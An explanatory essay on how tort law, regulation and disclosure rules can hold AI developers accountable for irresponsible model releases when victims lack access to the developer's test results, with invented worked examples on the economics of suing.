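# Holding AI companies accountable for irresponsible releases when the public knows little about their models

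## How a company is held to account for a product

A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, be sued by the people it hurt and come under pressure from a regulator. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) models face the same pressures. But customers, courts and regulators can only act on what they know, and most of the relevant facts about an AI model are in the company's own files.

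### Models, releases and what the developer keeps

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, compares it with the formula y = 3x + 1. Anyone can read that formula and see what it does. A modern model has a vast array of numbers, its weights, in place of the 3 and the 1. The developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides to release it, sets the weights by running a program that goes through enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. Even the developer can tell little from the finished weights about how the model will behave, so it has to find out by testing.

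The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts initiated by a group of governments, divides AI development into stages. The developer collects and filters the training data. It then trains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and refines it by alternating between further training and tests until the results meet its specifications. Finally, it builds the model into a system people can use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is the system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window and web access. Such systems often include filters that block harmful content.

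By launch day, the developer has the model's weights, training data and test results, along with internal staff messages about those results. Once people start using the model, the developer can also keep logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered. Outsiders see the model's answers and whatever the developer publishes, usually in a system card, which is a document about the model's abilities, tests and risks.

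A developer releases a model by making it available to people outside the company. It can do this through an app, through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model, or by posting the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, but they don't get the developer's test results or internal messages. The developer gets no logs from those machines and cannot recall the model.

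Some developers explain in detail how they build their models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test the most advanced ones. The report accepts that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about safety measures, testing procedures and governance at many AI companies. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party knows much more about a product than the other.

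### What makes a release irresponsible

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security before release, evaluating its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay the release or abandon the project if the system falls short. Ramakrishnan recounts that Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

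Askell and colleagues also set a standard for the result. The risk of harm must be one that most people would tolerate, given how severe the harm could be, and the estimate of that risk must rest on acceptable evidence. Without the requirement about evidence, a developer that had never looked for a danger could honestly report that it knew of none.

A release is irresponsible when the developer leaves out testing, safeguards or warnings that a careful developer would have provided, given what it knew or should have found out. US courts already apply a similar "should have found out" standard to other sellers, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to test. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the law treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal and holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert.

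A bad outcome does not prove that a release was irresponsible. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months somebody uses it to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The victims would suffer the same damage if the company had spent months trying to make the model write worms and had built filters that stopped every attempt, but somebody then got past them with a trick that no researcher had yet described. An outsider can get some evidence of whether the company was careful by testing how easily the model's safeguards fail, but what the company tested and what it knew on launch day are in its own records.

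A careful company can still be unlucky and release a model that causes harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A developer can also skip the tests and be lucky, in which case the release was irresponsible but nobody has an injury to sue over.

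### Customers, regulators and courts

Suppose that a company sells soda in glass bottles, and that some of the bottles burst.

Customers can switch to another brand. To do so sensibly, they need to know how likely a bottle is to burst and how bad the injuries would be, or at least that this brand is worse than its rivals. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI systems can learn such things in time, because buyers cannot evaluate a complex model directly, and if they wait for failures to come to light, the harm will already be done. A passer-by hit by flying glass cannot put pressure on the company by switching brands, because they were never a customer.

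A regulator can act before anyone is hurt if it knows how risky the product is. Askell and colleagues warn that without that knowledge, it may be too strict or too lenient. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission coordinates recalls and develops safety standards for ordinary goods. According to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), it evaluates products after consumer complaints or industry reports, so it too depends on others for information. Ramakrishnan calls US oversight of the development of general-purpose models "anemic and haphazard" and expects lawsuits to govern much of the field until that changes.

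An injured person who sues needs to know whose product it was and how it caused the injury. Depending on the kind of claim, she also needs to know what was wrong with the product or what the company did wrong.

### What the injured person has to prove

Most of these claims fall under tort law, the part of civil law that lets people seek compensation for wrongful harm. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have mostly developed case by case.

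Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Fathom, which has written on AI developers' duties, explains that only objectively unreasonable risk-taking counts as negligent. To show that the soda company was negligent, the customer has to point to more than the fact that glass can break, such as a pressure test the company skipped or an inspector who let cracked bottles through. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if the company broke a safety statute or ignored the industry's usual precautions, courts will generally treat that as strong evidence of carelessness.

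A negligence case focuses on people. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) argues for this focus on the workers who design, test and maintain an AI system, rather than on the system itself. Their work is what outsiders are least able to observe. Yet according to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. It mainly protects against bodily injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

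Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. The idea owes much to a 1944 decision of the Supreme Court of California in the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a bottle of Coca-Cola burst in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that makers should answer for defective products even without negligence. One of his reasons, which Ramakrishnan quotes, was that an injured person "can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process as the manufacturer himself is", so information asymmetry was an early argument for strict liability.

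In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included the rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The Restatement summarizes the law and does not bind courts, but most states have followed it on this point. Under its text, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a seller is liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care".

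Lawyers now distinguish between three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle that the others lack. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as glass too thin for the pressure inside, so every bottle has it. The third kind is a failure to warn, where the bottles may be sound but the company did not tell buyers about a danger they would not notice themselves, such as a full bottle bursting in the freezer.

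The word "strict" best fits manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that for design defects, most courts have the jury weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and for warnings, they ask whether the warning was reasonable. Both tests are close to negligence. For design defects, some courts also require the injured person to show that a safer alternative design existed.

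Users of a mass-market chatbot share the same underlying model, so a dangerous pattern in its answers is more like a flaw in every unit of a product than a flaw in one unit. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks it is probably wrong to treat such patterns as manufacturing defects. The two sides in court would instead argue about design, including whether the developer could have trained the model differently or filtered it better, and how much less useful those changes would have made it. The developer's own engineers are best placed to answer these questions, which makes the case harder for anyone suing.

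The injured person must also prove that the defect or the carelessness caused her injury. The crack may have made the bottle burst, or she may have cracked it herself by knocking it against the counter. The Supreme Court of Texas faced a similar dispute in 2007, in a case that CALI includes. Tiburicio Ledesma said that the rear axle assembly of his new Ford truck had come apart and made him crash, while Ford said that the crash had torn it apart. A jury awarded him $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that they must find a departure from Ford's specifications or planned output. It held that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect in Texas. The injured person has to identify the specific defect and rule out other causes, which for a manufacturing defect requires knowing the maker's specifications.

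AI can make it harder to hold a developer liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses a model to help steal somebody's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if she does, a court may hold that the criminal's act relieves the developer of liability, unless the developer could have foreseen that kind of misuse. Developers' public warnings about misuse make foreseeability easier to show. In other cases, such as the recent suits over suicides, the harm depends on the user's own decisions. In those cases, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects this test to be central to the negligence claims.

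The person who sues usually has the burden of proof on all these points, meaning that she must prove the disputed facts. If the jury finds the evidence about whether the company was careless evenly balanced, she loses, so missing evidence normally helps the company. Her main way to get that evidence is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over evidence. She can demand inspection records and earlier complaints from the soda company, or test results, staff messages and logs from an AI developer. But she has to file the suit first, based on what she could learn from outside the company, and discovery makes the case more expensive.

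### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, while someone who sells a service is normally liable only for negligence. A soda company sells a product. A dietitian who advises a client about soda sells a service, so a client harmed by bad advice has to show that the dietitian was careless. A chatbot resembles both, because the company distributes it in the same form to millions of people, like soda, but it often gives them advice, like a dietitian.

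US courts have traditionally treated software as a service rather than a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) gives two reasons: many judges applied product law only to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and they worried that liability for the ideas in a program would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Sharkey gives an example of how fine the line can be. A federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after readers ate poisonous mushrooms, but accepted that aeronautical charts, which pilots use directly, were products.

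More recently, some courts have treated software as a product when the developer designed it, marketed it to the public and controlled the feature that allegedly caused the harm. Sharkey argues that courts should consider mass production and the scale of possible harm. Under that approach, the standard version of ChatGPT would be a product, while a model that a developer tailored to one law firm's work might be a service. When Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026, no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product, although a federal court had already allowed product liability claims over some features of a chatbot.

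Whether a chatbot is classed as a product or a service affects what evidence an injured person needs. If it is a product, her case can start from the chatbot itself, which outsiders can at least use and partly examine. If it is a service, she has to show what people inside the company did or failed to do. Sharkey sees an advantage in product law's focus on defects in the AI rather than on developers' "often-opaque practices". That advantage is limited, because a claim about design still depends on what choices the developer had. Product law also requires commercial sale or distribution. If a model causes harm inside the company before release, or after the developer has given away the weights, Ramakrishnan expects that the injured person will often have to rely on negligence.

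## Why missing information makes accountability more expensive

When an injured person cannot see a developer's test results, her case is weaker and she has to spend more to build it. She may decide that suing isn't worth the money. If she doesn't sue, the developer pays nothing for the harm and has less reason to prevent the next one.

### The argument step by step

Askell and colleagues argue that companies would spend the right amount on safety if markets worked well and both companies and customers knew exactly how much harm to expect from each product. In practice they don't know, so lawsuits and regulation also have to push companies toward safety. For AI, Askell and colleagues doubt that markets, lawsuits and regulation together will be enough. Customers know little about the products, and companies and regulators may not know enough either. Much of the harm falls on people who aren't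 customers. Good regulation is hard to write, and the technology may advance too fast for anyone to keep up.

The points about knowledge support the following argument:

1. A developer that cares only about profit takes a precaution if it costs less than the losses it would save the developer.
2. Those losses come from customers who leave, regulators who impose penalties and injured people who sue, and all of them need information about the model before they can act.
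3. Much of that information is in the developer's files, and some of it does not exist because nobody has run the tests.
4. An injured person without the information is less likely to win and has to spend more on her case.
5. Some people with good claims therefore don't sue, and some who do sue lose.
6. The developer then expects to lose less than the harm it causes, so it skips some precautions that would have cost less than that harm.

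The assumption about profit is a simplification that Askell and colleagues use to study a kind of worst case. They don't believe it of AI companies, whose staff mostly want to help people. A developer that also cared about avoiding harm would test more than the argument predicts.

Customers have trouble judging AI models even when developers publish test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard tests as the more reliable models, so a customer comparing scores would have seen almost no difference. Customers also sometimes have little reason to check for problems. If a court buys biased software to help decide which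 defendants to hold before trial, the bias hurts the defendants, who had no say in the purchase.

Regulators can demand a developer's files, but the files may not contain the information they need. The EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models, SB 53, both call for assessments of large-scale risks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), both laws mostly leave open how to carry out those assessments, and experts have not agreed on a method. Engineers at a nuclear plant can list the ways its parts might fail and estimate how likely each failure is, but nobody can write such a list for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. Developers therefore lack some of the information too, and no disclosure rule can make them reveal what they don't know.

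Courts also face difficulty because several companies may have contributed to the harm. Suppose a small firm adapts a developer's model to answer questions for a pharmacy, and the chatbot tells a customer to take two medicines that are dangerous together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes what each party in such a chain knows. The developer knows the model's limitations and known failures, but not how others will use it. The firm that adapts the model knows the use, but often has less technical skill. The user knows best what she wants from the chatbot, but may not know about the failures the developer found. An injured customer may therefore need evidence from two companies, and each can blame the other.

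According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the law doesn't divide responsibility well. The maker of a defective model is hard to hold liable under product liability law. Contracts between the companies settle which of them pays the others, but give nothing to the person the companies harmed.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that a UK legal taskforce found no need for special AI liability rules, because English contract, negligence and product liability law can already deal with the harms. The taskforce may well be right about the law, but a person with an excellent legal claim may still be unable to afford to prove the facts.

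### When it is worth suing

Let p be the chance that an injured person wins, D the damages she would receive and c the cost of the suit. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, so suing makes financial sense only if

p × D > c.

Many injured people hire a lawyer who takes a share of any winnings instead of charging a fee, but the lawyer makes the same calculation before accepting the case.

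Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice and 20 people each suffer harm worth $2 million. Extra testing before release would have cost the developer $10 million and prevented all $40 million of harm, so the developer should have done it. A US court reasoned similarly in a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues recount, in which cargo was lost because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had no radio at the time, but leaving it out was careless because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo.

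Whether the developer has a financial reason to do the testing depends on how good the evidence is. Each victim has an even chance of winning if the evidence is good, such as a published test report that shows which checks the developer skipped. If it is poor, she has to hire experts to examine the model from outside and fight for internal documents, and she is still more likely to lose. The figures below are invented.

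| | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Damages (D) | $2m | $2m |
| Cost of suing (c) | $0.3m | $0.6m |
| Value of suing (p × D − c) | $0.7m | −$0.2m |
| People who sue | 20 | 0 |
| Developer's expected payouts | $20m | $0 |
| Does $10m of testing pay? | Yes | No |

The harm is the same in both columns, and so is the developer's carelessness.

The victims would decide not to sue only if both changes happened. If the chance of winning fell to 0.2 but the cost stayed at $0.3 million, suing would still be worth $0.1 million. If the cost doubled but the chance stayed at 0.5, it would be worth $0.4 million. Higher costs alone would leave the developer's expected payouts at $20 million, because everyone would still sue, but a lower chance of losing would cut them to $8 million, and the testing would no longer save the developer money.

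The developer would still save money by skipping the tests if a charity offered to fund all 20 suits. Every victim could then sue, and the developer would expect to pay 20 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $8 million. With all 20 suing, each victim's chance of winning would have to be above 0.25 for testing to save the developer money.

Poor evidence also keeps people with smaller injuries from suing. Dividing the cost of a suit, c, by the chance of winning, p, gives the smallest claim worth bringing, which is $0.6 million with good evidence and $3 million without it. A $1 million claim is therefore worth bringing only with good evidence, and a $100,000 claim isn't worth bringing in either case. Publishing more test results wouldn't help someone with a $100,000 claim unless it also made suits much cheaper.

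A little more information can greatly increase a developer's expected payouts or leave them unchanged. If suing costs $0.6 million, nobody sues until the chance of winning passes 0.3. If a disclosure raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.2, still nobody would sue, but raising it from 0.29 to 0.31 would increase expected payouts from zero to more than $12 million. Real victims differ, so payouts would rise more gradually.

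The example leaves out some factors that encourage testing and others that discourage it. A developer facing a lawsuit has to pay its own lawyers and may lose customers, which gives it more reason to test. But testing takes time as well as money, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious rival. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't keep cutting back on safety to beat each other to market. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

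### When regulation works better than lawsuits

If lawsuits put too little pressure on developers, a regulator could require the testing. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that decide which approach is better: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In a later survey, Shavell writes that the running costs of liability include legal services, the time of the people involved, and the courts.

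His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), turns some of this into mathematics. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). (This is a different p from the chance of winning a suit.) If the accident would do harm h, society does best when the company minimizes

x + p(x) × h.

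A company that worries only about lawsuits minimizes something smaller. Let q be the chance that somebody sues it after an accident and y the value of its assets, which is the most it can pay. It minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means whichever of the two is smaller. Take a company with $200 million that could cause $1 billion of harm and has an even chance of facing a suit. It plans as though the accident would cost only $100 million, a tenth of the real figure, and takes too little care.

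A regulator can require care directly, even when victims wouldn't sue or the company couldn't pay them. But in Shavell's model the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them based on the average risk. The safer companies then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

The best policy depends on how likely victims are to sue (q) and how much the company can pay (y). If victims always sue and the company can always pay, lawsuits alone are enough. If suits are very unlikely or the company has very little money, no policy does better than regulation alone. Between these extremes, it is best to use both. The regulator sets a lower minimum safety standard than it would without lawsuits, and the threat of suits leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires.

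AI doesn't fit this scheme well. Shavell counts a company's better knowledge as a point in favour of liability, because a company that knows it will pay for harm can match its care to the real risk. AI developers generally know more about their models than regulators do. But Shavell treats the chance of a suit as fixed, regardless of who knows what. To sue an AI developer, victims need the same files that give the developer its better knowledge. The more the developer knows that nobody else does, the less likely it is to pay. Its knowledge therefore favours relying on lawsuits only if victims can get that knowledge too.

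Shavell also notes that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, as with pollution. Some AI harms are like that. If fake articles and videos gradually make people trust online information less, nobody has a large enough loss to sue over or an obvious company to blame. Lawsuits work better when one person is harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice, because that looks more like an ordinary accident. An AI disaster could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Better evidence wouldn't solve that problem, because the developer's assets would limit how much victims could collect.

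### Sharing costs and multiplying damages

In the poor-evidence case, suppose that $0.5 million of the $0.6 million pays for experts to examine the model, and the other $0.1 million covers costs specific to each victim, such as obtaining her medical records. All 20 victims used the same model, so one examination can serve them all. If 12 of them split the cost of the examination, each pays about $42,000 for it and about $0.14 million in total. Each victim's expected winnings are still $0.4 million, so she can expect to gain about $0.26 million by suing instead of losing $0.2 million. Even if only two victims split the cost, each could expect a small gain.

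The coordinated California suits over ChatGPT could allow some sharing of this kind. But victims have to find one another, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay for the examination.

Sharing costs also does little to change the developer's behaviour unless the shared examination is better. Twelve suits, each with a 0.2 chance of success, mean expected payouts of $4.8 million, less than half the cost of testing. If the victims pooled their money for a more thorough examination that raised the chance to 0.5, expected payouts would rise to $12 million and testing would save the developer money.

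Another approach is to raise damages. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the victim's loss if, and only if, the person or company responsible had a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra money makes up for the cases in which the company escapes. The usual rule is to divide the harm by the chance of paying. In an example from *Deterrence and Damages*, the penalty for a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment would be four times the harm.

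In the poor-evidence case, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, so a victim who wins receives $10 million. Suing is now worth 0.2 × $10 million minus $0.6 million, which is $1.4 million. All 20 victims sue, about four win, and the developer expects to pay $40 million. That equals the harm it caused, so the testing is easily worth its cost.

US courts don't award punitive damages on this basis. They require egregious conduct. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) argues that they should drop this requirement, and that the Supreme Court's rough ceiling on punitive damages of ten times the ordinary damages makes no economic sense. The ceiling wouldn't matter much in the example, where the extra $8 million is only four times the ordinary damages. It would limit the award only if the chance of paying fell below one in eleven. The requirement of egregious conduct is a bigger obstacle. A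 victim would probably need the developer's internal messages to show that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway, and if she had those, her chance of winning would be higher than 0.2.

A court would also have to work out the right multiplier, which would mean counting the victims who never sued, including those who never learned that AI had played a part. If half of the 20 victims were in that position, the developer's chance of paying for any one injury would be 0.1 and the multiplier would be 10.

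The court could estimate this chance for each company or use an average for all of them. *Deterrence and Damages* points out that the two methods deter differently, because a company that behaves better is usually less likely to be caught. Imagine two developers whose chances of paying are 0.1 and 0.3. If the court uses a multiplier of 5, based on their average chance of 0.2, the first developer expects to pay half of the harm it causes and the second one and a half times the harm. That may be acceptable if the first developer's chance is lower because it is more careful, but if the chance is lower because it keeps few records, the average multiplier rewards it for keeping few records. A separate multiplier for each company would remove this reward, but the court would find the chance hardest to estimate for the company that had revealed the least.

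Courts may also punish the wrong companies. The example assumes that the developer was careless and the victims' only problem is proving it. In a real case, the evidence may be weak because the developer did nothing wrong. If courts sometimes hold careful developers liable by mistake, a multiplier of 5 makes each mistake five times as expensive.

### Whether good developers will speak up anyway

Perhaps buyers can infer enough from a developer's silence that outsiders don't need to force it to disclose information. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this idea in 1981. Because a company with a safe product has every reason to say so, buyers will suspect companies that say nothing.

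Suppose five developers sell similar models, and a customer should expect $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 of harm a year, depending on which developer she chooses. Each developer knows its own figure. Customers know the five figures but not which belongs to whom. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, $30, for all of them. The $10 and $20 developers then publish their figures, because they are below the average. The three silent developers now average $40, so the $30 developer publishes too. The last two average $45, so the $40 developer publishes. Only the $50 developer stays silent, and customers can infer its figure.

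*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows why this can fail. Grossman assumed that every company knows how good its product is, but if some companies haven't tested their products, a company's silence may only mean that it doesn't know.

Suppose there are five more developers that have not tested their models. Nobody knows their individual figures, but they average $30, like the others. The $10, $20 and $30 developers still publish. The silent group now consists of the $40 and $50 developers and the five untested ones, and it averages about $34. The $40 and $50 developers are better off staying silent and passing for untested ones. Customers now believe the $50 developer is about $16 safer than it is. The untested developers lose a little, because customers expect $34 of harm from them instead of $30. They would like to prove that they have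 no test results, but an outside auditor can't easily confirm that a company isn't hiding any. Polinsky and Shavell think the state has a better chance of finding out, because it can demand documents and make people testify under oath.

Buyers of AI models are probably in this second situation. They often can't tell whether a developer never ran a particular safety test or ran it and kept quiet about the result. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a company with good results can prove them, for instance by having a reputable independent body confirm them. That is difficult when experts haven't agreed on how to measure the risk. And buyers' suspicions don't protect people who aren't buyers, such as the targets of a scam written with the model.

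The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers share far more about their safety work than others. If the pressure on silent developers were enough to make them all disclose, nearly all would publish about equally detailed accounts. A developer may also stay silent to protect trade secrets, which makes its silence harder for buyers to interpret. The next section describes researchers' measurements of developers' transparency, which give a fuller picture.

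### The incentive not to test

A more worrying objection is that accountability may discourage companies from looking for problems. In 1997 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner made this argument about makers of toxic products. If victims have to prove that a chemical harmed them and nobody has studied it, its maker is safer from lawsuits if it doesn't study it either.

The worked example shows how this could happen with AI. A developer that runs no tests leaves its victims with poor evidence and expects to pay nothing. If it runs the tests, finds the danger and releases the model anyway, its own documents would give victims good evidence, and it expects to pay $20 million. It could instead fix the problem, but if the fix turned out to be expensive, it might regret having run the tests.

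A law that forces companies to publish what they find could make matters worse. Polinsky and Shavell compare forced and voluntary disclosure for a company that doesn't yet know how risky its product is. Suppose that customers will suffer either $2 or $6 of harm each, with equal probability, and that the company can find out which by testing. With a straight-line demand curve of the kind that they use in their appendix, its profits before the cost of testing might be:

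| Harm that customers expect | Profit |
|---|---|
| $2 | $64m |
| $4 | $36m |
| $5 | $25m |
| $6 | $16m |

If the company must publish whatever it finds, testing gives it an even chance of making $64 million or $16 million, an average of $40 million. If it doesn't test, customers assume the average harm of $4, and the company makes $36 million. So testing is worth $4 million to it.

Now suppose the company can keep bad results secret, and half of the silent companies are hiding them. Customers then expect $5 of harm from a silent company, halfway between the $4 average for untested products and the $6 for bad ones. A company that tests makes $64 million if the news is good and $25 million if it is bad, an average of $44.5 million. One that doesn't test makes $25 million, so testing is worth $19.5 million. If testing costs $10 million, the company will test only when it can hide a bad result.

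Society may still be better off with forced disclosure, because customers find out about the bad products. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either policy can be better, but they find no simple rule for when each one is. Shavell's earlier model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to disclosure. He concluded that sellers who may keep quiet have too much incentive to gather information, and that making them disclose what they know is socially desirable.

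The finding about hidden test results also depends on whether companies can use those results to improve their products. In Polinsky and Shavell's model of negligence they can't, because a company decides how carefully to make its product before it learns how risky the product is. AI developers can retrain a model or add filters when a test goes badly, which gives them a reason to test even if they must publish the results. It also means the public loses more when developers don't test, because they don't fix the problems a test would have found.

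If strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its product does, customers don't need to worry about the risk or about whether the company publishes its results. The company still wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price. But the customers' protection depends on victims receiving full compensation, as they always do in Polinsky and Shavell's model. In the poor-evidence example they receive nothing, and strict liability would still leave them to prove the defect and the cause of the harm.

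A more direct solution is to require companies to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control what companies find out, it should make them disclose all of it. Existing rules require much less. US bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. A regulator can only require the tests it thinks of. Jackson and colleagues find no agreed method even for estimating the largest risks from AI, so a fixed list of tests would probably miss a lot.

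US courts already hold sellers responsible for what reasonable tests would have shown, so a developer should in principle gain no legal advantage from not knowing the results. But the victim has to show which test a careful developer would have run and what it would have found, and she may have to pay experts to run it.

Records can help a careful company too. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of how a company manages risk can substantially reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. An AI developer that tested thoroughly, fixed what it found and kept the records would have a good defence. The records are a legal risk mainly for a developer that found a problem and didn't fix it.

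### Protecting companies that report risks early

If developers fear that their own test results will be used against them, the law could treat those that disclose the results more leniently. Such a rule is called a safe harbour, and it protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets the rule's conditions.

Kierans and colleagues propose something close to this. They point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps US nuclear companies' payments after an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to voluntarily accept demanding documentation standards, with a federal body certifying compliance. They acknowledge that capping payments doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. In Shavell's formula, the cap works like a reduction in the company's assets. If it were $8 million in the worked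 example, a developer would never spend $10 million to avoid paying it, however good the victims' evidence was.

Protection for reporting alone has a similar problem. Suppose a developer discovers the danger shortly before release. If it reports the danger, the victims will have good evidence and it will expect to pay $20 million. If it says nothing, it will pay nothing, because the victims will have poor evidence and won't sue. Any discount short of complete immunity would still leave the developer paying more if it reports.

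A discount could work if somebody funded the victims' suits, so that silence cost the developer $8 million. Just to make reporting no worse than silence, the law would then have to cut damages by 60 percent for developers that report, to $0.8 million per victim. The victims would still sue, since each suit would be worth $0.1 million to them. But the developer would now expect to pay $8 million whether it reported or stayed silent, so it would no longer be worth spending $10 million on testing. The public would learn about the danger, but the developer would have no financial reason to remove it.

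A better rule would keep ordinary damages for developers that report and charge the others more. With the multiplier of 5, a developer that didn't report would expect to pay $40 million, compared with $20 million for one that did. A developer would save money by reporting or by spending $10 million to prevent the harm. The higher damages would have to apply to developers that never ran the tests as well as those that hid the results, because otherwise the cheapest option would be not to test.

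## What outsiders can learn about a model

In the worked example, the victims sued only when they had good evidence. Until they sue and can use discovery, victims depend on what the developer publishes, other people's tests of the model, and information from reviewers, incident reports and employees. To judge whether a release was irresponsible, they need to know which safety tests the developer ran, what it found, and how it responded before launch.

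### What developers publish

Outsiders can read about the developer's tests in the model's system card, but the developer writes the card and chooses what to include.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The researchers listed 100 pieces of information that a company could publish and gave each company a point for every one it disclosed in enough detail. The list covers what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after release. Seven of the 13 companies sent the researchers reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six themselves.

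The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and what effects the models have. The lack of information about use is a particular problem for an injured person, because she can't tell whether the answer that hurt her was rare or whether thousands of other people also received it.

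Developers publish more about their safety tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may score well by recalling the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will answer real customers.

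The average rose sharply in 2024 and then fell almost all the way back:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method probably explain part of this. In 2024 the researchers let companies submit previously unpublished information, which produced much of the rise. In 2025 they revised the list and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and it was still one of the three highest scorers.

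The scores range from 14 to 95, which is further evidence that customers' suspicions don't push every developer to publish. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than any pressure on the whole industry. But they also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than those selling to consumers. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy than consumers do.

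Companies have also made promises about safety that outsiders struggle to check. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 smaller ones and searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept each one. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

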